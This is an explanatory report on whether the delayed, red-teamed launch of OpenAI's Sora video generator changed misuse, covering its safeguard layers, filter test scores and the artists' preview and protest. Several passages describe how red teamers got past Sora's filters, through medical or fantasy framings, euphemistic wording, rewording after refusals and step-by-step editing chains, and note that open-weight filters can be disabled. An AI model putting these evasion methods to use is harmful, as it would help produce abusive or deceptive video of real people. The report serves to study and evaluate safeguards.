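# Did testing AI video and voice generators for months before release change how they were misused?

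## What is a delayed launch, and what would show that it changed misuse?

A delayed launch is a release in which a developer shows an AI model to the public but for months lets only red teamers, artists or chosen partners use it. Red teamers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful or forbidden output so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Several companies launched video and voice generators this way between 2022 and 2024. The best-known case is Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced Sora on 15 February 2024 and at first limited access to selected artists and red teamers, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. Paying ChatGPT users got access on 9 December, almost ten months later. Voice Engine, an OpenAI model that copies voices,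 was still in limited preview a year after its announcement.

The length of a delay is a poor measure of the safety work done during it, because safety testing was only part of what OpenAI did before releasing Sora. In its February announcement, *Creating video from text*, the company said it was showing Sora early to get feedback from outsiders and to give the public a sense of what was coming. Crouse (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, reported that OpenAI also spent the months building a faster version.

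### How the generators work, and where the filters sit

Sora is a diffusion model, which means it was trained to remove random noise that had been added to real videos. To make a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by the user's text, until a clear picture remains. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) says that the model works on many frames at once, which is how a person can leave the shot and return looking the same. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards.) Sora can also animate an uploaded photograph. This feature matters a great deal for misuse because the photograph may show part of a real person's likeness, which is their recognisable face, body or voice.

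A voice-cloning model is trained on many hours of speech from many speakers. Given a short sample of a new voice, it computes a numerical description of the voice's distinctive features, such as pitch, timbre and accent, then generates speech that matches that description and the text the user has typed. The model doesn't need retraining for each speaker, so a short recording can be enough. Real-time cloning now runs on consumer hardware, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

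Developers can guard against misuse at five points. Before training, they can remove sexual or violent material from the data. When a user types a prompt, a classifier (a model that sorts material into allowed and forbidden) can block it. Other classifiers can check uploaded photographs or recordings, and the finished output before the user sees it. The developer can also monitor an account over time and penalise or ban its owner. Sora launched with safeguards at all five points. Many developers also add provenance marks, which identify a file as AI-made through visible watermarks, hidden signals or C2PA metadata (a signed record of origin). These marks may help people recognise a fake, but they do not stop anyone from making one.

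A hosted model runs on its owner's servers, so every request has to pass through the owner's checks. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Its checks on prompts, uploads and output are separate software that users can delete. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such tools "trivial" to disable. For example, Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a classifier meant to block sexual images, and anyone who downloaded the model could switch it off. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

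Filtering the training data is a more durable safeguard because a user cannot simply delete it. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the first Stable Diffusion models with version 2, which Stability AI trained on data stripped of adult content. Their searches for sexual images on a large model-sharing site returned more than 179,000 hits for the first models and 128 for version 2. Version 2's unpopularity may explain part of that gap, since users also complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. However, fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, can teach a model what its makers left out. Training a LoRA, a small add-on file, does this with little computing power.

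### From GPT-2 to a range of release options

The practice began with text models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI called this staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

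OpenAI acknowledged from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Other developers had also released larger language models before the last stage of GPT-2's release. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, to give the field one complete test of staged release, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

There was little visible misuse after nine months of caution, possibly because the caution worked. The model may also have been too incoherent to be worth misusing, and OpenAI itself thought that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable. Or some misuse may have gone unseen, since OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The same three explanations are possible for nearly every launch since then that was followed by little visible misuse.

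GPT-2's stages also differed from Sora's. OpenAI released increasingly large versions of GPT-2 for anyone to download, but kept Sora on its own servers and gradually let more people use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places both approaches on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Toward the open end, developers have less control and outside research is easier. A leak can also make a model more open before its developer intends. Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

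### Three ways a delay could change misuse

A misuse profile describes who misuses a tool, for what, how often and with what harm. These four parts can change independently. A ban on uploading faces might deter thousands of teenagers who would have humiliated a classmate, but not a few organised fraudsters, so misuse would become rarer while the average case became more harmful. We therefore learn little from a finding that misuse went down unless we also know which parts changed.

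A delay can help most directly by improving safeguards. Testers find a gap, the developer closes it, and the fix still works after the public gets access. Only the first two steps can be seen before launch, and OpenAI wrote in February 2024 that it could not predict "all the ways people will abuse" its technology. If this mechanism works, the abuses that testers looked for should be rarer on the delayed model than on a similar hosted model launched quickly. But a company can also red-team a model in secret and announce it on the day of release. A public delay adds a wider pool of testers and a warning to everyone else.

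A delay might also help simply because a capable tool arrives later. Ten months without a harm are worth having even if nobody learns anything in them, provided that misusers do not switch to another tool, which is known as substitution. Commey (2026) models substitution in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* Suppose the members of a group find an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. After *t* years, the share still without one is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing the model at once therefore adds *q* × e^(−λ*t*) to what the group can be expected to do at that date, where *q* is the model's usefulness to them. For sophisticated misusers, Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95, an average wait of about a year. At that rate, a little over half of them would have found a substitute within Sora's ten months.

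For opportunists, who use whatever tool is easiest to get, Commey suggests that the rate may be close to zero, so withholding a model would stop nearly all of them. These rates are assumed rather than measured, and the one for opportunists looks doubtful for video and voice generators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many tools for making harmful fakes are free or cheap, require no technical skill and allow anonymous use. Where such tools are available, a casual misuser can find a substitute about as fast as a professional.

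Finally, other people may use the delay to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that limit who gets a capability, including staged release, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once people have it. Adaptation can make misuse harder or riskier, stop an attempt from succeeding, or repair the damage afterwards. For voice-cloning fraud, that might mean criminal penalties, banks no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, and compensation for victims. A delay does none of this by itself. A researcher who credits the delay with reducing harm in this way needs to find an institution that changed something during the delay and because of it.

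In Commey's model, an early start protects people only if defenders finish before misusers find a substitute and before the public release. If both rates are constant, the chance of this is μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where μ is the rate at which defenders finish and τ is the length of the window. If defenders need a year on average and λ is again 0.95, a ten-month window gives them about a 40% chance of finishing in time.

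### The counterfactual

A delay changed misuse if misuse differed from what would have happened had the same developer released the same model at once and its rivals had acted exactly as they did. Kapoor and colleagues argue for this sort of comparison, based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual pictures or videos of a real person that someone makes or shares without consent. People had already used image-editing software to make such images for years, and had used a single chat bot built on older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues judge that newer open-weight models still added a good deal of risk, because people could tune them to depict a chosen person and pass the tuned models to users with no skill.

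The effect of a delay can be measured by misuse of the delayed model or by misuse of all models. Hardly anyone outside the test group could use Sora between its announcement in February 2024 and its release that December, so the delay was bound to keep misuse of Sora itself low. Whether fewer people were harmed overall depends on what would-be misusers did instead. Assuming that rivals would have behaved the same without the delay is a simplification, since an impressive demonstration may spur them on. Treating Sora as the same model throughout is also a simplification, because it changed slightly between February and December.

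No company has released the same model both with and without a delay. Researchers therefore have to compare different periods, or compare a delayed model with one released quickly. In either case, price, quality, popularity, company policy and the spread of other tools vary along with the delay.

### The evidence available, and what it misses

Developers' own tests give the most exact figures. They usually report recall, the share of forbidden items that a classifier catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Both depend on the test set. OpenAI tested Sora's filters for several kinds of forbidden content on about 200 samples each, so one miss changed the score by half a percentage point. It tested the filter for deceptive election content on about 500 synthetic prompts. Precision also falls when forbidden requests are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is forbidden, and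 a filter catches 98% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 9% of its flags will be correct. These tests can show that a filter works on known examples, but not how many people try to make forbidden content or where they go after a refusal.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer scores the system, but auditors who depend on the company for early access may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access. Even an independent auditor can't detect everything. Solaiman notes that some effects appear only after release, when it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular system.

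Incident reports record actual harm, but unevenly. Most of what is known comes from databases of individual cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and victims of fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Raza (2026) adds in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that one fake video of a head of state draws international coverage, while telephone scams and abuse among schoolchildren surface mainly in periodic summaries. The timing of an incident can still rule out some explanations. In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised transfers of $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. OpenAI had not yet announced Sora, so Sora's release cannot explain that fraud. Surveys reach people who never report anything. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual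 intimate images of them. But a single survey cannot show a trend, and victims seldom know which tool the offender used.

Hotlines count reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) every year, which makes them the best source for trends. According to figures Raza cites, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. A rise that steep is unlikely to come from better detection alone. But the count does not separate the effect of any one launch from the effects of other generators that appeared or improved in the same months. The categories can also be broad. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, but Kamachee and colleagues point out that the total mixes generated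 images with other things, such as written guides to grooming.

Studies of user communities come closest to linking misuse with particular models. Kamachee and colleagues counted how often ten popular families of open-weight video models came up in searches of forums and model-sharing sites, and compared each family's share of the sexual content with its share of the ordinary content. They had to use sexual content in general as a proxy for non-consensual sexual content, and they could not see what people make and share in private. Their counts also describe only one point in time. In November 2025 they found that Grok Imagine, a hosted generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, accounted for a smaller share of the sexual posts in their Reddit sample than of the ordinary posts. Weeks later, people were using Grok's image editor to make non-consensual sexualised pictures, and its output of sexualised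 images peaked at 7,751 an hour.

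## What did testers and artists find before Sora's release?

Sora is the best-documented delayed launch, although most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from OpenAI. When the company announced Sora in February 2024, it began giving early access to red teamers, whom it described as specialists in areas such as misinformation, hateful content and bias. It also began giving access to artists, designers and filmmakers, who used the model for their own projects and gave the company feedback.

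### Ten months, by date

In early 2024 testers used a version of Sora without the filters that customers would later face. Such a test can show what the model is able to produce, and therefore what the filters will have to catch, but not whether the filters work.

Outside testers did not begin using the Sora product, with its upload feature, editing tools and successive versions of its filters, until September. Testers in nine countries continued into December and tested more than 15,000 generations, according to OpenAI. OpenAI reports no outside red teaming between the earlier round and this one, though artists were using the model for most of that time. Outside red teamers therefore spent about three of the ten months testing a version close to the one subscribers got.

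OpenAI's acknowledgements list 20 individual red teamers and one company, Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They mention no government body. In February, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey had welcomed OpenAI's caution but asked in The Independent what access the new AI safety institutes had been given. An institute could have tested Sora without asking for credit, so the acknowledgements don't show whether any had access.

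### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI gave different reasons at different times for not releasing Sora broadly. On the day it announced Sora, a spokesperson said the company had no plans for a broad release soon because it was still working on misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of AI-made video, according to Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024).

A month later Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than DALL·E, the company's image generator (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). She said OpenAI had concentrated on making the model as capable as possible and would only now start making it cheap and easy to use. She also said the company would not release anything it lacked confidence in "when it comes to how it might affect global elections".

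In September OpenAI gave another explanation, telling the broadcaster CNBC that Sora was still a research project "due to conversations with policymakers", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo as the company courts Hollywood*. That month The Information reported that OpenAI was training a new version of the model. The old version reportedly took more than ten minutes to produce a clip, and the filmmaker Patrick Cederberg had to generate hundreds of clips to get a usable one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora reportedly gets an upgrade*.

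On 31 October, a Reddit user asked whether computing power or safety was holding Sora back. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, replied that the company needed to perfect the model, get safety and impersonation right, and scale up its computing power. NBC Los Angeles reported the exchange in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while*.

There is good reason to believe Weil about the computing power. The February model needed roughly ten seconds of processing for each second of video. At the launch in December, OpenAI demonstrated a replacement, Sora Turbo, that made four ten-second clips in 72 seconds, according to KrASIA's *OpenAI’s Sora is finally here with a Turbo version to boot*. That is 1.8 seconds of processing per second of video, more than five times as fast, though the live demonstration may have run on more hardware than customers get. Even then, heavy traffic forced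 OpenAI to stop accepting new accounts, and Crouse found sign-ups open again only by 16 December. Processing capacity was still scarce in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the service was using a lot of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

So OpenAI probably couldn't have offered the February model to millions of people at a reasonable price, even with perfect filters. If Sora could realistically have launched in, say, September or October instead of December, then safety work delayed it by a couple of months rather than ten. Nobody outside the company can give the exact figure, because the red teaming and the product work went on at the same time. It is just as hard to tell whether the elections affected the launch date. Sora came out five weeks after the US presidential election, which fits Murati's remarks, but the faster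 model seems to have become ready at about the same time.

### What the red teamers found

The red teamers tried to produce sexual, violent and illegal content, material about self-harm, and misinformation. They used plain and disguised requests, uploaded many kinds of images and videos, including some of public figures, and tested the editing tools separately and together.

Testers found that certain medical, science-fiction and fantasy framings in text prompts weakened Sora's filters on sexual content until OpenAI added further protections. Suggestive or metaphorical wording sometimes got past the filters too, because the model could infer what the user wanted from a prompt that contained nothing obviously forbidden. Testers who kept trying could also learn from the refusals which wording to avoid. A filter may therefore work much less well against repeated attempts than against the first,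 which is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual prompts.

OpenAI had seen many of these problems before with still images. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published four months before the Sora announcement, reported that early users had sometimes obtained nudity in medical scenes and that harmless words could stand in for forbidden ones. It also found that the image generator occasionally depicted public figures whom nobody had asked for by name. OpenAI said it had used the medical examples to improve DALL·E 3, yet medical framings caused trouble again with Sora. OpenAI doesn't say why. The fix may not have carried over to the new model, or filters developed for still images may miss things in video. The company had said publicly in February that it would reuse DALL·E 3's safeguards, so Sora could be expected to inherit some of their weaknesses.

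Testers' findings about uploads and editing were more specific to Sora. Besides animating a photograph, users could extend a clip, change it with a new prompt, blend it with another or use a storyboard to specify what should appear at particular moments. Testers found that they could turn a harmless upload into sexual, violent or deceptive video. They could also start each step from the most worrying result of the last, until they reached material that no single prompt would have produced.

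Gradual editing like this is hard to police because each request may ask for only a small change to a clip that the filters have already accepted. A system that judges each step separately can miss what the user is working toward. OpenAI had screened uploads before Sora, and its *DALL·E 2* page describes filters on both prompts and uploaded images for an image generator released in 2022. But testing only Sora's response to text would have missed the problem with the editing tools. OpenAI responded by tightening its filters on uploads, especially those that showed people, and by adjusting its blocklists and the thresholds at which its classifiers intervene.

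OpenAI didn't publish enough to show how much safer these changes made Sora. It released the scores of the finished filters, but no earlier scores to compare them with. It also didn't report what share of the 15,000 generations broke its rules, or which of the gaps remained open at launch. For DALL·E 3, it did publish some before-and-after results. One test used 64 difficult images, many of which were harmless except for a small sexual area, and the original classifier caught one of them. After engineers cleaned up the training data, created artificial examples with a small offensive patch in an otherwise innocent picture, and made the classifier examine several parts of each image, it caught 50.

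Also, 15,000 videos is not a large number for a consumer product. The cheaper of the two subscriptions that included Sora allowed up to 50 videos a month, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), so 300 subscribers could make 15,000 in their first month. If a certain failure occurs once in every 50,000 requests, a random sample of 15,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of including it. Red teamers do better than random sampling because they look for weak spots, but misusers do too, and they have much more time.

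### What OpenAI learned from the artists

The artists' programme was far larger than the red teaming. More than 300 users in over 60 countries made over 500,000 requests in about nine months, or around six per person per day.

Much of their feedback was about the tool's quality. Tim Brooks, one of Sora's lead researchers, said in March that early users wanted more control than a text prompt gave them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's video AI Sora will not be released "anytime soon"*. But the artists also influenced what Sora would permit. Gizmodo reported that when the Wall Street Journal asked about nudity, Murati said OpenAI was working with artists to decide how flexible the tool should be. OpenAI eventually concluded that a storytelling tool had to allow more in some sensitive areas than a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT.

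The programme also had some value for safety. OpenAI put some of the artists' prompts into its test sets, along with prompts from red teamers and a language model. Prompts from real projects help a developer see whether a filter will block legitimate work. They are less informative about misuse, because people a company has invited and can identify are unlikely to attempt fraud or make sexual images of a classmate. Adding the 500,000 requests to the 15,000 generations would therefore overstate how much safety testing took place.

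In one case the artists' feedback led OpenAI to weaken a safeguard. Sora put a moving watermark on its videos by default. Artists complained that it got in the way of their work, and OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. Those files still carried C2PA metadata, and OpenAI's investigators had an internal tool for checking whether a clip came from Sora. But the watermark was the only mark an ordinary viewer would notice, since most viewers never inspect metadata, which can also be lost when somebody records the screen or uploads the file to a site that strips it out.

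The decision was not unreasonable, since a filmmaker can hardly use footage with a logo moving across it, and a determined deceiver might crop or blur the logo anyway. But it made casual deception easier, and OpenAI attributes the decision directly to what it learned during the preview. Longer testing doesn't necessarily lead to stricter safeguards if many of the testers are prospective customers.

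The artists also valued the ability to make videos from pictures of real people. This was the feature that worried OpenAI most, so at launch the company opened it only to a small pilot group, with close monitoring and a ban on pictures of minors.

### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024, less than two weeks before the release, some of the artists used their own credentials to connect Sora to a public page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anyone could type a prompt there and get a video. Elwes (2024) reports in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* that visitors made 217 videos before OpenAI cut the connection about three hours later.

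Elwes, Akten and colleagues explained why in the accompanying open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*. They wrote that OpenAI had promised them roles as early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. Hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, for what they called minimal compensation. The signatories also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They stressed that they weren't opposed to AI as an artistic tool, and encouraged other artists to try open-source video generators.

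OpenAI paused access for all the artists while it investigated. According to *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), a spokesperson said that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use the tool. The spokesperson also said that hundreds of artists had helped OpenAI set priorities for new features and safeguards, and that the company would continue to support artists with free access, grants and events.

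The statement partly answered the charge of exploitation, since the artists had chosen to join and could stop at any time. It did not address the complaint about approval, which matters more for judging the preview as a safety measure. If OpenAI decided which videos the artists could share, the public saw only videos the company had approved. An artist who found a disturbing failure could report it to OpenAI but could not freely show it to anyone else.

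The protest also showed that a few dissatisfied testers can easily interrupt a delayed launch, but that the owner of a hosted model can recover quickly. Goldman pointed out that the artists had shared access to Sora, not its code or weights. OpenAI could therefore shut everyone out the same day.

### Footage that breaks no rule

WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to document human rights abuses, also criticised the testing. Three days after the launch, its executive director argued in *OpenAI's Sora Is Here. There Is Still Time To Prepare* (Gregory, 2024) that OpenAI had concentrated on forbidden content and paid less attention to videos that mislead through their context. People have long passed off real footage of one event as footage of another. With a generator, they can make a clip to fit the false story, and the details hardly matter as long as viewers see roughly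 what they expect.

Suppose someone asks Sora for a video of a crowd running down a city street at night. Neither the prompt nor the video contains anything forbidden. The harm begins when the user posts the video with a caption claiming that police have just opened fire in a particular city, and by then OpenAI's filters are no longer involved. A red teamer looking for broken rules could generate the same clip and record it as a success for the safeguards.

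Gregory described two other ways acceptable footage can deceive. Viewers tend to trust shaky, handheld video as the work of a real eyewitness. WITNESS had raised this with OpenAI, though the company didn't invite it to join the red team. Sora can also continue a still picture forward in time, so someone could start with a real photograph and invent what happened next.

The criticism is about emphasis, since the red teamers did test for misinformation and OpenAI had built a filter for deceptive election content that took visual style into account. Gregory credited the company for the filter but noted that elections are only one setting for political deception. He also thought Sora was still too poor at human movement to produce convincing protest footage, but expected it to improve.

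In its system card, OpenAI acknowledged that a video of a protest could serve either art or disinformation, and wrote that preventing every such use would be "not practical nor advisable". That is hard to dispute, since a filter strict enough to stop all of them would also block a lot of ordinary filmmaking. But testers could still have measured the danger, for instance by showing volunteers Sora clips with false captions and recording how many believed them. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It relied mainly on provenance marks to deal with deception that depends on context, and it had just made the most visible of those marks optional for paying users.

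## Which safeguards shipped with Sora, and how well did they work?

OpenAI built most of Sora's safeguards from systems it already ran for DALL·E and ChatGPT, and added a few for video. The safeguards overlapped, so a request that got past one check could still be blocked by another. OpenAI published test scores for three kinds of content: sexual material, deceptive election videos and pictures of children.

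### One request, step by step

Suppose that in January 2025 a subscriber asks Sora for shaky phone footage of a named senator stuffing a ballot box. OpenAI doesn't give the exact order of its checks, but the request would go through roughly the following stages.

OpenAI checks the text against blocklists of forbidden words and phrases and runs it through a general moderation classifier, the same one it offers to outside developers. Either check can lead to a refusal. The senator request contains nothing sexual or gory, so it may well pass both.

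A language model then rewrites the prompt, mainly to improve the videos, since Sora was trained on long, detailed captions and many users type short prompts. The rewriting also removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms and avoids the style of any living artist the user has named. The senator might become a grey-haired man in a dark suit. The user still gets a video, though not the one they wanted, and learns less about the limits than they would from a refusal.

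OpenAI also customised a version of its GPT language model to look for deceptive content and for material that belongs to someone else. This filter receives the text, any upload and the output together, so it can catch a combination whose parts look harmless on their own. A language model is slow for a filter, but OpenAI runs the check in the time a video already takes to generate. This is the stage most likely to stop the ballot-box video, because OpenAI set the filter to look for election scenes that show fraud or other illegal acts.

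OpenAI runs further checks on uploaded pictures and videos. Software from Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology, compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejects confirmed matches and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A second Thorn tool looks for uncatalogued abuse material. Another classifier estimates whether a picture shows someone under 18, and if it appears to, Sora will not animate it. If only the text refers to a minor, Sora may still make a video, but with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

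Output classifiers check the finished video for nudity, violence, minors and misuse of a person's likeness before the user sees it. OpenAI samples two frames a second for child safety and one a second for election deception. For a 20-second clip, the longest Sora could make, that is 40 and 20 frames out of 600 at 30 frames a second. Sampling saves computing power, and most forbidden scenes last longer than a second. However, still frames reveal little about movement, and sometimes the movement makes a scene abusive or misleading. If the child-safety classifiers classify a video as unsafe, OpenAI blocks all of it.

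OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and a moving watermark to videos that pass the checks, though paying users can download videos without the watermark. After that, OpenAI relies on user reports, and on automated systems and human reviewers that look for suspicious patterns of use. It can remove a video and penalise its maker, who can appeal the decision.

| Safeguard | Where it came from | Link to red teaming |
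|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | DALL·E 2 and 3, extended | None stated |
| Blocklists | DALL·E 2 and 3, with additions | Testers' results informed the lists |
| Prompt rewriting | Similar to OpenAI's other products | None stated |
| General moderation classifier | Existing OpenAI service | OpenAI adjusted classifier thresholds after testing |
| Customised GPT filter | Customised for Sora | No specific link |
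| Under-18 classifier | Built for Sora | None stated |
| Output classifiers | Partly DALL·E's image classifier | OpenAI strengthened output filtering after testers found gaps |
| Stricter checks on uploads of people | Adjusted for Sora | Testers' findings led to tighter checks |
| Internal search for Sora videos | Built for Sora | None stated |

OpenAI could probably have shipped many of these safeguards in February 2024, since it already had the components for them. The months before release gave it time to build the under-18 classifier and adapt its older filters to video. OpenAI says red teaming also led to more layers of protection, but doesn't identify them.

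### How well the filters caught sexual content

OpenAI tested its filters for nudity and suggestive content with about 200 requests that broke its rules. The checks on prompts and uploads stopped 97.25% of them, and adding the checks on finished videos raised the figure to 97.59%.

Nearly all the blocking happened before Sora generated anything. Of every 200 requests, only five or six reached the output classifiers, which blocked fewer than one on average. That sample is far too small to judge how well they work, although they matter most when a clever prompt has got past the earlier safeguards.

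The filters let through the remaining 2.41% of requests, but some of these may have produced tame videos because OpenAI had removed the most explicit material from Sora's training data. However, the company gives only a combined score for its mixed set of test prompts. The filters probably did worse on the red teamers' prompts, which were written to defeat them, than on the others.

The test also used only forbidden requests. A filter that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how much legitimate work the filters blocked. OpenAI tested for violence and self-harm too, but the system card has no scores for either, or for the likeness filter, which is the most relevant to impersonation.

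### Telling children from adults

The results for the under-18 classifier are more informative because OpenAI published the counts. It tested the classifier on 4,974 images. The classifier was supposed to label realistic pictures of children "child" and everything else "not child", including cartoons and sketches of children, which OpenAI allowed if they were not sexual.

| Images | Number tested | Classified as "child" |
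|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 |

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. Of its 1,921 "child" labels, 1,555 were correct, a precision of 80.95%. Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were fictitious children that the classifier treated as real. Without those, precision would have been about 97%.

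For child safety, it is better to refuse a drawing by mistake than to accept a photograph of a real child, because the refusal annoys a user while the photograph could contribute to serious abuse. But the classifier wrongly flagged 31% of the fictitious children, which was a considerable burden on legitimate users. Someone making an animated film for families would have run into these errors often.

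Precision was probably lower in ordinary use, because real children made up almost a third of the test images but probably a far smaller share of subscribers' uploads. If one upload in a hundred showed a real child and the rest showed real adults, only about 27% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that age-estimation models may systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain racial groups, so adults in those groups may be wrongly flagged as children more often, but it gives no results by race.

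### Deceptive election videos

In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23% of the forbidden prompts (its recall), and 88.80% of the prompts it flagged were forbidden (its precision).

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 prompts were forbidden. If half were, the filter wrongly flagged about 31 of the 250 harmless ones, or 12%. It should wrongly flag a much smaller share of everyday requests if the harmless test prompts were hard to tell apart from forbidden ones, as a request for a video of voters queuing outside a school might be.

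A bigger weakness is that the prompts were synthetic. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write them and another version of GPT to filter them. Two related models may overlook the same things, such as local slang or a visual reference that only voters in one region would understand. The score is good evidence that the filter recognised obvious cases, but weaker evidence that it would stop an experienced propagandist.

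### What happens after thirty tries

A misuser can try repeatedly, so a low pass rate of 2.41% can still lead to a success. If every try had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − (1 − 0.0241)^*n*, or about 22% for 10 tries, 52% for 30 and 91% for 100. Thirty tries were well within an ordinary subscriber's monthly allowance. Unlimited generation in a "Relaxed" mode was also on offer over the 2024 holidays, according to *Sora moderation and review*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum.

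If five requests in 200 get through, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, so the chance of at least one success in 30 tries could be anywhere from 22% to 83%.

Real tries are not independent, either. Someone who submits the same forbidden prompt 30 times will usually get the same refusal each time. If a given prompt either always passes or always fails, repeating it leaves the chance of success at 2.41%. But people can reword a prompt after a refusal, as Sora's red teamers did. If a misuser's chance per try rose to 5% after the first ten tries, the chance of at least one success in 30 would be 72%.

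Bans reduce the chance that a misuser succeeds by trying repeatedly. If each blocked request carried a 10% risk of losing the account, only about 19% of misusers would succeed within 30 tries, because most would lose access first. If OpenAI banned everyone after five blocked requests, about 11% would succeed.

These ban rates are invented for the example. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a policy page last updated in May 2026, lists warnings and account termination among the company's penalties. OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any earlier ones, but the page doesn't give a fixed number of strikes.

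A banned user may also open another account. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a Philippine marketing company that had used ChatGPT to write political comments in bulk. OpenAI believes the company tried several times to return after the first bans. Each new Sora account needed a paid subscription, which would deter a casual user more than a business.

Logging helps mainly after a user has succeeded in generating a prohibited video. A series of refusals followed by an accepted request is itself a warning sign, and a reviewer who notices it can remove the video and ban the user. The ban may prevent more videos, but neither step can retrieve a copy the user has already downloaded.

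### The limit on uploading real people

OpenAI let only a small group of early testers upload pictures of real people, and said it would extend the feature as it improved its protections against deepfakes. The testers also faced particularly strict moderation, a block on nudity and reminders of the rules inside the product, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI allowed only accounts in a pilot group to upload pictures of people. Unlike a likeness filter, this limit didn't depend on whether the person shown might object or whether the requested scene could harm them. OpenAI still had to detect people in uploaded pictures, and it doesn't report how often that failed. But detecting a person in a photograph is much easier than working out what a user intends to do with it. Users outside the pilot also couldn't get around the limit by rewording their prompts.

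The limit covered a gap in prompt rewriting. Removing a senator's name from the prompt makes it harder to generate the senator's face, but an uploaded photograph can still supply it. The limit mattered even more for private people, for whom it was probably Sora's strongest safeguard. Sora was unlikely to be able to reproduce the face of a subscriber's classmate or former partner from text alone, so an upload was practically the only way to make a recognisable video of them.

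The restriction on uploading images of people also stopped filmmakers from animating pictures of actors who had consented. OpenAI still restricted uploads of photorealistic people when it launched Sora's successor in September 2025, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. After ten months with the first Sora, the company was evidently not convinced that its filters were enough on their own, at least for a newer model. It later allowed these uploads if the user attested that the people shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*.

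Two other restrictions limited who could use Sora. Users had to be adults, and at launch the product was unavailable in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI did not present the regional exclusion as a safety measure, but the exclusion reduced the number of people who could misuse Sora while it was new.

### Misuse recorded before Sora 2

OpenAI released the first Sora on 9 December 2024 and followed it with Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Neither the first Sora's system card nor OpenAI's threat reports from those months give a misuse rate, such as the share of requests that the filters blocked or the number of accounts banned per thousand users.

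OpenAI sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. That total covers all of OpenAI's products and doesn't show how many reports involved Sora, or whether the number rose when Sora launched. Several reports can also concern the same user or file.

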